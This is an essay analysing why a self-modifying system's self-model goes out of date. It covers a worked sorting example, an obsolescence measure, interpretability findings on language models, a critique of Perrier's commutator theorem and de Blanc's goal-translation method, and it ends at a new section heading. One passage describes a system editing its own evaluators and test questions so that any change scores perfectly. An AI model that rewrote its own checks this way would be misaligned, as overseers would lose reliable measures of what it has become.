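# Self-modification and self-knowledge: why rewriting a system tends to make its self-model obsolete, and whether it can keep track of its own changes

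## What is a self-model, and when is it out of date?

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, weights, memory or instructions. (Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and they determine how the network turns an input into an output.) A program modifies itself when it overwrites some of its instructions while running, and an agent built on a large language model does so when it edits the standing instructions it will work under later. The version that runs after the change is called the successor. Many such systems also have a self-model, which is the information a system holds about itself. This could be a file that lists a program's functions and their speed, or the information a language model uses to answer questions about what it does well and badly. A rewrite may change the system without updating its self-model.

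Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace the idea of machines that redesign themselves to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that machines might one day design more capable successors. Such a machine would have a practical use for a self-model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes that an agent with limited computing power learn a model of itself, much as it learns a model of its environment. With only a model of the environment, the agent could not adequately evaluate whether a change to itself would be an improvement, or evaluate an action that would protect it from damage. If the self-model describes an earlier version of the agent, the agent will judge its next change using incorrect information.

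### Models as sources of answers

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Minsky defined one thing as a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use the first to answer their questions about the second. The model is good to the extent that its answers match those the observer would get from the thing itself. Minsky thought that leaving the observer's questions out of the definition would lead to circular definitions or vague talk of "essential features".

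Minsky also doubted that anyone could open up an intelligent machine and find its knowledge in one region and its general machinery in another. It is therefore safer to define a self-model by its function than by its location, as whatever a system stores or can compute that answers questions about that system. The definition includes what a system can compute because a program may be able to answer a question about itself without having stored the answer. If it holds its own text, it can work out what it would do in a hypothetical situation by running that text through an interpreter, a component that carries out instructions one at a time.

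### A program that changes its sorting routine

Suppose a small program sorts lists of 1,000 numbers in ascending order. It has a sorting routine, an updater that installs a new routine when it finds one that needs fewer comparisons, and a self-model, which is a text file that describes the program.

The first routine is bubble sort. It compares each number in the list with the next and swaps the two if the first is larger. After one pass the largest number is at the end, so each later pass can skip one more number than the pass before. The plain version never stops early, so its passes make 999, 998, 997 and so on down to 1 comparisons, a total of 499,500.

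The updater then installs merge sort, which repeatedly splits the list in half until each piece is a single number. The routine then merges the pieces in pairs, each time taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. For *n* items it needs at most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − 2^⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 comparisons, where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 1,000 items the logarithm rounds up to 10, so the limit is 10,000 − 1,024 + 1 = 8,977.

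The text file has not changed, but its description of the code is now false, and the running time it gives is at least 55 times too high. Its description of the output (the same numbers, smallest first) is still true.

The updater could instead make a faulty edit to bubble sort, changing one comparison sign from > to <. The file's account of the code would then be wrong by a single character, and the routine would still make 499,500 comparisons. But it would now swap two numbers whenever the first is smaller, so every list would come out largest first. If the 1,000 numbers are all different, none would end up in its correct place.

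### Levels of description

Whether a self-model stays accurate after a change therefore depends on what it describes. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, by what algorithm, and in what physical form. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) use the same two sorting algorithms to explain these levels in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. Sorting a list of names is the task, bubble sort and merge sort are two ways of doing it, and a laptop or a person with index cards can carry out either one.

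They define the relation between the levels precisely using supervenience, a notion from philosophy. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first cannot change unless the second does. Marr's coarser levels supervene on his finer ones, so the physical details determine the algorithm, which determines the task. The reverse does not hold, because many finer states can fit the same coarse description.

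For self-models, this means that a change in the code can leave a coarser description true, as switching to merge sort does with the description of the output. But if a coarser description becomes false, something finer must have changed as well, so any complete description of the finer level must now be false too. The size of a code change does not determine how much it affects the output. Switching to merge sort replaces nearly every line of the routine and leaves every output correct, while reversing the sign changes one character and makes every output wrong.

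Self-modifying systems need a somewhat different set of levels from Marr's. The finest level is the program's code or the network's weights. Next is the internal mechanism, the steps and intermediate results that lead from input to output. Behaviour is which outputs follow which inputs. Abilities are what the system can accomplish and with what resources, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Goals are the standards by which it chooses. In the sorting program, the goals are ascending order and few comparisons, and the updater contains them.

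In a neural network, the second level is hard to work out from the first. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) points out that training, not a programmer, produces a language model's algorithms, which are spread over billions of weights. Researchers have to infer them from the model's errors, its similarity judgments and measurements of its artificial neurons. A system could hold a perfect copy of its own weights and still have no usable description of its mechanism.

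Marr's top level needs splitting because a system's goal and its mapping from inputs to outputs can differ when the system fails. Chandaria and colleagues treat the two as one thing, which does no harm while the system works. After the faulty edit, though, the sorting program still has ascending order as its goal but produces descending order, so a correct description of its goal would be a false description of its behaviour. Software engineers had already found a similar division useful. In *Models@run.time*, a survey of 271 papers on programs that keep a model of themselves while they run, Bencomo, Götz and Song define such a model as a self-representation that emphasises the system's "structure, behaviour, or goals".

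Abilities differ from behaviour, a distinction cognitive scientists call competence versus performance. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Someone who had seen only lists of 30 would have overestimated the model's general ability to count. Two routines with identical outputs can also differ widely in speed, so a description of abilities may depend on the mechanism even where a description of behaviour does not. The five levels therefore do not form a simple order.

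### Measuring accuracy and obsolescence

Minsky's definition leads directly to a measure. Write down a set of questions about the system, put them to the self-model, and compare its answers with the facts. For a self-model *M*, a system *S* and a stated set of questions *Q*:

accuracy(*M*, *S*) = (questions in *Q* that *M* answers correctly about *S*) ÷ (all questions in *Q*)

A missing answer counts as a wrong one. Obsolescence is then the fall in accuracy when the old self-model meets the new system:

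obsolescence = accuracy(*M*old, *S*old) − accuracy(*M*old, *S*new)

Here are ten questions about the sorting program, two for each level. The third column gives the text file's answers, which are all correct for the original version.

| Level | Question | Text file | After merge sort | After the reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Does the routine call itself? | no | yes | no |
| Code | Which sign stands in the comparison? | > | ≤ | < |
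| Mechanism | Does it compare only neighbours in the list? | yes | no | yes |
| Mechanism | Does it manage without a second list? | yes | no | yes |
| Behaviour | What comes out for 5, 1, 4, 2, 8? | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 8, 5, 4, 2, 1 |
| Behaviour | Does the smallest number come first? | yes | yes | no |
| Abilities | What is the most comparisons it makes on 1,000 items? | 499,500 | 8,977 | 499,500 |
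| Abilities | Can it sort 1,000 items in 10,000 comparisons? | no | yes | no |
| Goals | Which order is the program meant to produce? | ascending | ascending | ascending |
| Goals | Should a routine with fewer comparisons replace this one? | yes | yes | yes |

The file starts with an accuracy of 1. For the merge sort version, four of its ten answers are correct, so its accuracy is 0.4 and its obsolescence is 0.6. For the version with the reversed sign, seven are correct, so its obsolescence is 0.3. By this measure, the harmless change made the self-model twice as obsolete as the ruinous one did.

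That result follows from giving code, mechanism and output equal weight. A user who cares only about the output would ask only the two behaviour questions, and on those the file's obsolescence is 0 after the switch to merge sort and 1 after the sign is reversed. A programmer about to edit the routine would ask about the code, and if the list had a question for every line, the reversed sign would hardly lower the score. An obsolescence figure is hard to interpret without its question set, and one figure per level is usually better than a single total. Guessing can also inflate the score, because six of the ten questions have yes-or-no answers and a file filled in by coin toss would get about three of them right.

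The measure also distinguishes obsolescence from plain error. A self-model that was false all along is a bad one, but no change has made it out of date. If the file had contained the figure 8,977 from the beginning, it would have been wrong about bubble sort and right after the change to merge sort, so its obsolescence on that question would be negative.

Language-model researchers already work with stated question sets. SAD, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests a model's situational awareness, roughly its knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it runs in, across seven task categories. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024), a study of self-consciousness in language models, uses 1,000 two-choice questions from four parts of SAD that are the same for every model, and leaves out the questions that SAD tailors to particular models. That makes sense for comparing models,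 but the tailored questions would be more useful for measuring obsolescence, because a self-model cannot go out of date on a question whose right answer never changes.

Both scores must use the same questions, and the change must not alter what counts as a correct answer. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues more generally that every modification must leave some structure unchanged, since otherwise there is "no determinate object whose modification can be tracked". For ordinary software, that structure lies outside the program, in archives of past versions and the records of whoever installs it. Perrier worries about systems that could also edit their own evaluators, their self-models and the tests that determine whether they are still the same system. If the sorting program could rewrite the ten questions along with its routine, it could score 1 after any change.

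### Learning, self-modification and separate successors

*Q* and *M* can stay the same whether a system rewrites itself, learns or is replaced, but the three cases differ in who makes the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalizes the first case. An ordinary agent has a policy, a rule that picks its next action from what has happened so far, and its actions affect the agent itself only through what it later perceives. In the self-modifying version, each action has two parts, *a*ₜ = (*ǎ*ₜ, *π*ₜ₊₁). The first part acts on the environment, and the second sets the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that sets its current policy again does not modify itself, and an agent with only one available policy is an ordinary agent. In a second model, the action can change the agent's goals by setting its next utility function, the measure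 by which it values outcomes.

In ordinary learning, a fixed rule written by someone else adjusts the system. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program changed how it played as it gained experience, but its learning algorithm stayed as Samuel had written it. Ren and colleagues class such programs as advanced learning systems rather than fully self-improving ones. Their formal definition is broader. It counts a change of weights as self-improvement if the signal behind it comes from the agent's own activity, such as examples it generated or judgments it made, even if an outside procedure does the updating. By that standard, Samuel's program looks like a borderline case, because it learned partly from games against itself. The difference between ordinary learning and self-improvement is one of degree, and either can make a self-model out of date. However, an agent that edits its instructions has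 at least handled the edit, while a network under training may have no information about what the training procedure is doing to it.

The definition excludes temporary states. Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent's lasting configuration (its weights, prompts, memory, tools and control logic) from the working state it discards when a task ends. For example, a record that bubble sort is on its third pass becomes false a moment later, even though the system hasn't modified itself.

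A system can also build its successor separately. The sorting program might write a second program that contains merge sort, start it, and shut itself down. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, from the late 1940s, works this way. As Perrier notes, the machine builds from a description that it copies and does not rewrite during construction. The old version can stay intact beside the new one, which makes them easier to compare, and the builder may or may not pass on its self-model. If it passes on the old text file unchanged, the obsolescence is 0.6, the same as for the edit in place. "Successor" therefore covers both a program edited in place and one built separately.

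### Three ways of staying accurate

A self-modifying system might keep its self-model accurate by predicting, carrying over or rebuilding. Predicting means working out what the successor will be like before making a change. The updater could use the formula for merge sort to enter 8,977 in the text file before it installs the routine. Carrying over means updating the self-model in the same step that changes the system, so that the updater cannot replace the routine without also replacing the lines that describe it. The run-time models that Bencomo and colleagues survey rely on such a link, which engineers call a causal connection. A change in either the system or its self-description produces the matching change in the other. Rebuilding means making a new self-model after the change by inspecting or testing the new system, for example by reading the new routine or by running it on a few thousand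 lists and counting the comparisons.

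## Why does rewriting a system tend to falsify its earlier description?

Predicting, carrying over and rebuilding a self-model all take effort, which would be wasted if most rewrites left the old one true. There are three main reasons to think they don't. What one part of a system does depends on other parts, so an edit can falsify statements about parts it never touched. The meaning of instructions depends on their interpreter, so changing the interpreter changes what the same instructions mean. The new structure may also lack things that the old description named. Each of these happens in only some rewrites, so they can only support a claim about a tendency, and judging its strength takes evidence from real programs and networks.

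### Parts that depend on other parts

Suppose a program monitors a water tank. Line 3 reads the temperature in degrees Celsius, and line 40 sounds an alarm if the reading is above 100. The program's self-model describes line 40 as sounding the alarm above 100 °C. The program then rewrites line 3 to read the temperature in Fahrenheit. Line 40 has not changed, but it now sounds the alarm above about 38 °C, so the self-model's description of it is false.

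The narrower entry "line 40 compares the reading with 100" would have stayed true. The premise is therefore about descriptions of function, meaning what a part does for the rest of the system, which are the descriptions people usually want. In principle, one edit can falsify the functional description of every part that depends on the edited one, directly or through other parts. In a chain of 20 parts where each uses the previous part's result, editing the first part puts all 20 descriptions at risk, while editing the last part puts only its own at risk.

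Neural networks have dependences of this kind too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between positions in a text), another layer partly compensated. An earlier measurement of the second layer's contribution would then be wrong, even though nobody had edited that layer. However, disabling a layer typically affected only a small number of later ones.

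Later work on the same effect suggests that changing one part of a system can also make descriptions of the unchanged parts obsolete. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried a little more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the core's signal by measured amounts, then reversed it, and measured other neurons they had left alone. One neuron in Llama-3-8B initially pushed slightly against the right answer (−0.10 on their scale) but ended up supporting it (+0.25). In Qwen2.5-7B, the change was from −5.7 to +8.7.

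An entry such as "this neuron works against the correct verdict" would have become false with no change to the neuron. But the neuron had been following one rule throughout. Within the range of signals that occur in normal use, its contribution was close to a straight line:

*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core's signal (1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is full reversal), *own* is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each component's line to three values of λ and tested it on two values they had held back. The median prediction error was 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero.

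A self-model that contained γ and *own* could therefore give the right answer both before and after such a disturbance, while one that contained only the neuron's current contribution could not. At least some of the error caused by dependence comes from omitting it from the description. However, the response levelled off past full reversal, and the researchers changed signals during a run rather than weights. The size of γ also tended to follow how well the core's output weights lined up with the neuron's input weights, so rewriting either set could change γ itself.

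An agent that revises its own instructions can change how it handles old tasks when it edits text that those tasks share with new ones. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested agents that worked through several groups of tasks while editing one set of instructions for all of them. After one group of tool-use tasks, the instructions included a policy on when to hold back and ask for clarification. The next group looked similar and used the same tools, but the model reversed the policy. In another sequence, where the groups came from visibly different domains, an editing method called GEPA added a new section for each domain and kept the earlier science sections word for word. The instructions grew from 4,372 characters to 7,621, and measured forgetting was zero. In these two sequences, an earlier description of the agent became false only when new text replaced the old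 text it was based on.

### Changes to the interpreter

What a program does depends on its interpreter, the software that runs it, so replacing the interpreter can make a description of the program's behaviour false even if the code stays the same. In Python 2, an older version of the Python programming language, 7/2 gives 3 because dividing two whole numbers drops the fraction. In Python 3, it gives 3.5. If ⟦*p*⟧ᵢ is what program *p* does under interpreter *i*, then a description of *p*'s behaviour stays true when *j* replaces *i* only if ⟦*p*⟧ᵢ and ⟦*p*⟧ⱼ agree on the inputs the description covers.

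The old and new interpreters often agree. Programmers regularly replace an interpreter with a faster one for the same language, which makes entries about speed false but leaves entries about output true. The premise applies only when the new interpreter treats some instruction differently. The effects can then be very wide. A faulty line affects the parts that depend on it, but a new rule for division affects every line that divides and everything that depends on those lines.

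In an agent built on a language model, the weights determine how the agent interprets its written instructions. Those instructions might include "check each answer before submitting it", and the self-model might reasonably include "the agent checks its answers". A change to the weights can stop the checking while leaving both texts intact. Such changes can even cause total failure on a task. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), one model's edit to its own weights reduced its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to zero.

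A stored self-model also depends on the code that interprets it. Suppose a program's text file contains the entry "last tested 03/04", and an update switches the program from day-first to month-first dates. The program will now report that it was last tested on March 4 instead of April 3. Neither the file nor the date of the test has changed, so locking the file against edits would not have prevented the error. But if a self-model is whatever answers questions about the system, it includes the code that reads the file, which the update changed.

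### Terms with nothing left to refer to

The self-model's entry "The third pass makes 997 comparisons" was true of the sorting program's first routine. Merge sort has no such pass, so the entry no longer refers to anything. This complicates the accuracy measure, which uses the same questions to test the self-model before and after a change. Someone has to decide whether to count a question about the third pass as a failure, drop it or reword it. Dropping such questions makes the old self-model look more accurate than it is, because the remaining questions use only terms that the change didn't affect.

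Researchers can look for lost and new terms in neural networks using a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of features for two networks at once. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Each dictionary entry has one direction for each network. If one of these shrinks to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the other network.

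*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat-tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A standard crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features for both models, produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but many of them were in the base model too. Its training penalises long directions, so it can shrink the base model's direction for a feature to zero when the feature is only weaker there. It can also represent the feature in the base model by a combination of other dictionary entries. A different training method largely avoided both errors and left a set of features that did seem new, including ones for false information, personal questions and various kinds of refusal.

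The old terms should fit worse when the new system is built differently. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense network, which uses all its weights on every input, with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each input through only some of its sub-networks. The crosscoder classed 18,940 features as shared, but many of the paired directions did not match, and some were exact opposites. These mismatches are better evidence than the paper's other finding, that the features did not separate cleanly into those of one network, those of the other and those of both. Features had separated cleanly in earlier comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, but Minder and colleagues found that this was an artefact of the penalty on long directions.

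### The size of an edit

A system can decide how much of its self-model to recheck by counting the lines or weights it has changed, but only for a description of the code itself. If that description has one entry per weight, the number of false entries equals the number of changed weights. At the other levels of description, the size of an edit doesn't determine how much becomes false.

A very large edit can have no effect on behaviour. Take a network with one hidden layer, *y* = *C*φ(*Bx*), where *x* is the input, *B* and *C* are matrices of weights and φ is a function applied to each hidden unit separately. Reordering the hidden units means shuffling the rows of *B* and the columns of *C* in the same way. If *P* is the matrix that does the shuffling, then

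(*CP*ᵀ)φ(*PBx*) = *CP*ᵀ*P*φ(*Bx*) = *C*φ(*Bx*)

The first step works because φ treats every unit alike, so the shuffle can come before or after φ. The second works because *P*ᵀ undoes *P*. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (2026) starts from this symmetry, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how such symmetries divide the possible weight settings into classes whose members compute the same function. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. A shuffle can move nearly every weight in the layer, yet any true description of the network's behaviour stays exactly true. An entry such as "unit 7 responds to dates" becomes false, but only because the unit now has a different number.

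A tiny edit can also ruin a network. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set one of Mistral-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Setting two of the largest weights to zero in each of five other models barely changed their accuracy. The researchers chose those weights by size alone, whereas the Mistral weight came from earlier work that located such weights by the spikes of activity they cause, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The five models may have fragile weights that choosing by size missed.

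Another experiment in the same paper has better controls. OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, initially scored 60.65% on the same questions. Training only its 4,096 largest weights lowered the score to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights, in the layers that contain most of the largest ones, raised it to 64.18%.

The size of an edit can also be unclear. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematical word problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed matrices spread the influence of these numbers across the network's layers, so an edit that is tiny when stored becomes very large when applied. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training 13 numbers on example solutions instead gave only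 83%.

Ordinary programs are less fragile than the Mistral result might suggest. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and Fast (2012) made random changes to 22 programs and found that over 30% of the changes left a program able to pass all its tests. Some of these changes fixed bugs the tests had missed, so they must have altered the program's behaviour. A description covering only what the tests check would therefore stay true after over 30% of the changes. A complete description of the program's behaviour can't stay true after a larger share, and the share is probably smaller.

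Deliberate rewrites are more likely than random ones to make a self-description obsolete, because a system usually rewrites itself to change something, most often what it can do or how fast. If the rewrite succeeds, a complete earlier description of that ability must now be false. This follows without the three premises, which are needed to explain why a rewrite so often also falsifies entries it was not meant to affect.

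### Perrier's formal version

In a paper on superintelligence, Perrier tries to prove this tendency as a theorem. Perrier treats each possible state of a system as one axis of a vector space, so that anything acting on states becomes a linear operator, which one can write as a matrix. The update operator *U* takes a state to the next one. The discrimination apparatus *D* represents the tests the system uses to tell its own features apart. The self-representation *R* takes a state to a self-model. Perrier enlarges the space to include the self-models, so *U* can act on them as well as on states.

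The order in which two operators act can make a difference, and the commutator measures it:

[*U*,*R*] = *UR* − *RU*

In a product, the operator on the right acts first. *UR* therefore means "describe, then update", and *RU* means "update, then describe". If the commutator is zero, both orders give the same result. For any state *s*, the definition gives

*RUs* − *URs* = −[*U*,*R*]*s*

*RUs* is the description that the system produces after the update, and *URs* is its earlier description after the update has acted on it. Perrier's theorem, the expansion or propagation theorem, gives conditions under which the two differ. It assumes that *R* consists of *D* combined with other operators that commute with *U*. In the simplest case *R* = *ADB*, where *A* and *B* both commute with *U*. Since *U* can then move past *A* and *B*,

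[*U*,*R*] = *UADB* − *ADBU* = *A*(*UD* − *DU*)*B* = *A*[*U*,*D*]*B*

If *D* occurs more than once, a product rule gives one term for each occurrence. For example, [*U*,*DD*] = [*U*,*D*]*D* + *D*[*U*,*D*]. Every term in [*U*,*R*] contains [*U*,*D*], so if the update and the tests do not commute, the update and the self-representation generally do not commute either. The exceptions are when the terms cancel each other or when one of the other operators reduces a term to zero, which Perrier calls annihilation.

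The theorem is meant for what Perrier calls class A systems, in which a state breaks down into features and the tests that distinguish them, an update can change both, and the self-model identifies each feature by how the tests distinguish it from other features. Perrier's examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and evaluates the results on benchmarks, and Promptbreeder, a program that evolves prompts for language models. Reflexion-style agents, which keep written notes on their mistakes, are outside the class because their updates do not change the tests. Self-models that refer to features by fixed external labels are also outside it, which excludes much ordinary software documentation.

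Perrier thinks every modification needs some structure that stays unchanged. A corollary limits what that structure could be, since any operator that commutes with both *U* and *D* must also commute with [*U*,*D*]. Perrier also argues that a system is not fully self-modifying if the update cannot reach this structure, as with the fixed kernels in many real designs, but that the structure may not stay steady if the update can reach it.

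The smallest example has two states, *s* = (1, 0) and *t* = (0, 1). The update swaps them. The system has one test, for whether it is in the first state, and its self-representation is simply that test. With the rows of each matrix separated by a semicolon,

*U* = (0 1; 1 0) and *R* = *D* = (1 0; 0 0)

*R* leaves *s* unchanged and turns *t* into the zero vector. If the system starts in *s* and describes itself before updating, *Rs* = *s*, so *URs* = *t*. If it updates first, *Us* = *t*, so *RUs* = 0. The commutator is (0 −1; 1 0), which takes *s* to *t*, so both sides of the identity equal −*t*.

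If the system keeps the description it made before the update, *Rs* = *s*, that description is now false. It does not appear in the identity. The two descriptions that do appear are both correct. *RUs* = 0 means that the test for the first state has failed, as it should, since the system is now in the second state. *URs* = *t* names that second state.

### What the theorem establishes

Two more examples, neither of them Perrier's, show the limits of what the theorem proves. If *R* is the identity operator, the self-model is a complete copy of the state. The identity commutes with every *U*, yet a copy made before the update becomes false as soon as the update changes the state, so a zero commutator does not mean that an old description is still true. It also does not mean that the self-model is any good, because *R* = 0, which gives an empty description of everything, commutes with every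 *U* too.

Even if neither case counts as a self-model built from tests, as the theorem requires, tests can also produce the identity. The test *D* = (1 0; 0 −1) leaves the first state unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. It does not commute with the swap. But a self-representation that applies it twice is *DD*, the identity, and the two terms of the product rule cancel exactly. The theorem's exceptions therefore include a perfect self-description made entirely from a test that the update disturbs.

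The new description can still be correct when the commutator is non-zero. In the two-state example, *R* and *U* do not commute, but running *R* again gives the right answer about the new state. Rerunning *R* is the simplest form of rebuilding.

Carrying over can also work perfectly. If *U* has an inverse, the system can replace *R* with *R*′ = *URU*⁻¹ at the same time as it changes its state. Then

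*R*′*Us* = *URU*⁻¹*Us* = *URs*

and the new self-representation, applied to the new state, gives exactly the old description after the update has acted on it. In the example *R*′ is (0 0; 0 1), a test for the second state. This can fail if the update has no inverse. Suppose *U* sends both states to *s*. To match the old description, *R*′*s* would have to equal *URs* = *s* if the system started in the first state, and *URt* = 0 if it started in the second. No operator can do both, because the update has erased the difference between the two histories.

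This creates a difficulty for Perrier's reading of the algebra, which takes [*U*,*D*] ≠ 0 to represent an update that alters the tests. When *U* has an inverse, the natural formula for the altered tests is *UDU*⁻¹, which differs from *D* exactly when *U* and *D* do not commute. But a system with altered tests would describe itself using *R*′, and then the discrepancy disappears. The identity applies the original *R* to the new state, so it models a system that has changed but still describes itself by the same means, which is nearly the opposite of what class A is supposed to capture.

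The theorem is more relevant to obsolescence if the update instead leaves stored descriptions alone, as the sorting program's updater left the text file alone. Then *URs* = *Rs*, and the identity compares the new description with the old one. A non-zero result means that the stored description no longer matches the one the system would now write. Even so, the theorem mostly restates in algebra that a description changes when the features it describes do.

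The theorem shows that when an update disturbs the tests a self-model is built from, describing the system and then updating it generally gives a different result from updating it and then describing it. It does not show that the new description is false, that no accurate self-model can exist after a rewrite, or how many statements a rewrite falsifies. Perrier's stronger conclusion, that self-reference in such systems is "structurally incapable of stabilising its own referent across update", needs a further premise that rules out replacing *R* with *R*′. The comparison with the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") does not supply that premise. In Perrier's algebra, the liar arises when one commutator is zero, while class A systems have a different commutator that is not zero. Also, two descriptions made at different times can differ without contradicting each other. Perrier also links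 the result to an obstacle that Löb's theorem raises to proving things about a successor, but the commutator alone involves no proofs.

### Translating old terms into new ones

Perrier's formalism uses the same vector space before and after the update, so every old term still has an axis to refer to. It therefore cannot represent the loss of vocabulary. De Blanc (2011) addresses that problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

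De Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, so the agent needs to translate it into the new model. De Blanc's translation method is for models of the environment, but it would apply to a self-model if the old and new models were of the agent's own program.

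The method covers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensory reading in each state. The old model has subscript 0 and the new one has subscript 1. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over the old states. If *u* is the value the goal assigns to each old state, applying φ and then *u* assigns a value to every new state.

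To find φ, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model can stand in for the other. Start with a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in reverse. The predicted sensory readings should match as well. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*ᴋʟ, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best maps are those that minimise

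Σₓ *D*ᴋʟ(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*ᴋʟ(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*ᴋʟ(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*ᴋʟ(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two terms with *A*. This conflicts with the accompanying explanation, and the matrix sizes do not generally fit. The version above follows the explanation.)

The paper's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for the best maps from ten random starting points. In the best result, the two end cells of the new corridor correspond to the old ends, and the second and fourth cells correspond to the old second and third. The middle cell corresponds to the old second cell with probability 0.503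 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, so the agent still aims to stand at the right end.

The goal survives because both models contain a right end that the agent can sense. The old model has no term for a middle cell, so the translation loses most of what distinguishes that cell. De Blanc describes the round trip from the new model to the old and back as close to leaving everything in place, but in the published matrix the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours.

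The translation can select between two readings of a goal that were equivalent in the old model. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. De Blanc's φ gives the fourth cell of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of 0.496, so the agent would go to the fourth cell, one step from the right end. A programmer who had meant "third from the left" would have wanted the middle cell. In the four-cell corridor, both descriptions referred to the same cell, so the old goal did not specify which one was meant.

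The situation is worse when the two models have little in common. De Blanc imagines an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The online article *ontology identification* discusses a similar case, in which an agent's goal is to make diamonds and its programmers have defined diamond by its carbon atoms. De Blanc's minimisation would still return its best map between two such models, and every new state would still get a value, even if the map was poor. The agent would again have a usable goal, but perhaps one with little connection to the original. The only warning would be the remaining mismatch, and de Blanc does not propose how large it must be for the agent to reject the translation.

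De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and de Blanc lists how to handle replacing them as an open problem. This is a serious restriction for self-modification, since a rewrite can easily give a system a new tool or a new kind of input.

A later paper, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), gives conditions under which a good translation must exist. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them using different hidden variables. Once the value of either agent's hidden variable is known, *X*₁ must give no further information about *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to translate into the second agent's terms, whatever those are, if and only if it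 can also be worked out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone.

In one direction, any information present in both observations must pass through whatever accounts for their connection, so the second agent's variable must contain it. In the other direction, the second agent might use *X*₁ itself as its hidden variable, in which case the first agent's concept will translate only if *X*₁ determines it. The same argument applies to *X*₂.

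Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at thermal equilibrium, the temperature of the whole can be measured from any large enough region, and once it is known, the details of one region give no information about those of a distant one. The exact positions of the atoms in one region can't be recovered from other regions in this way. De Blanc's classical agent might therefore do better to define its goal in terms of temperature than in terms of the movement of atoms.

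Such variables do not always exist, however, and the guarantee requires both models to make the same predictions about the observations. Agents often replace a model because its predictions have failed, as in the corridor. If a system reorganises its code without changing its observable behaviour, old terms in its self-model that meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are certain to translate, but if its behaviour also changes, the theorem does not guarantee that the terms describing that behaviour will translate.

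## How completely can any system describe itself, even before it changes?

A rewrite can make a self-model obsolete only if the model was accurate beforehand. Philosophers, logicians and physicists have found limits on how accurate a self-model can be, even in a system that never changes. These limits depend on what the model describes. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, but no general method can work out everything that code will do, and no part of a physical system can register the whole system's present state.

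### Programs that produce their own text

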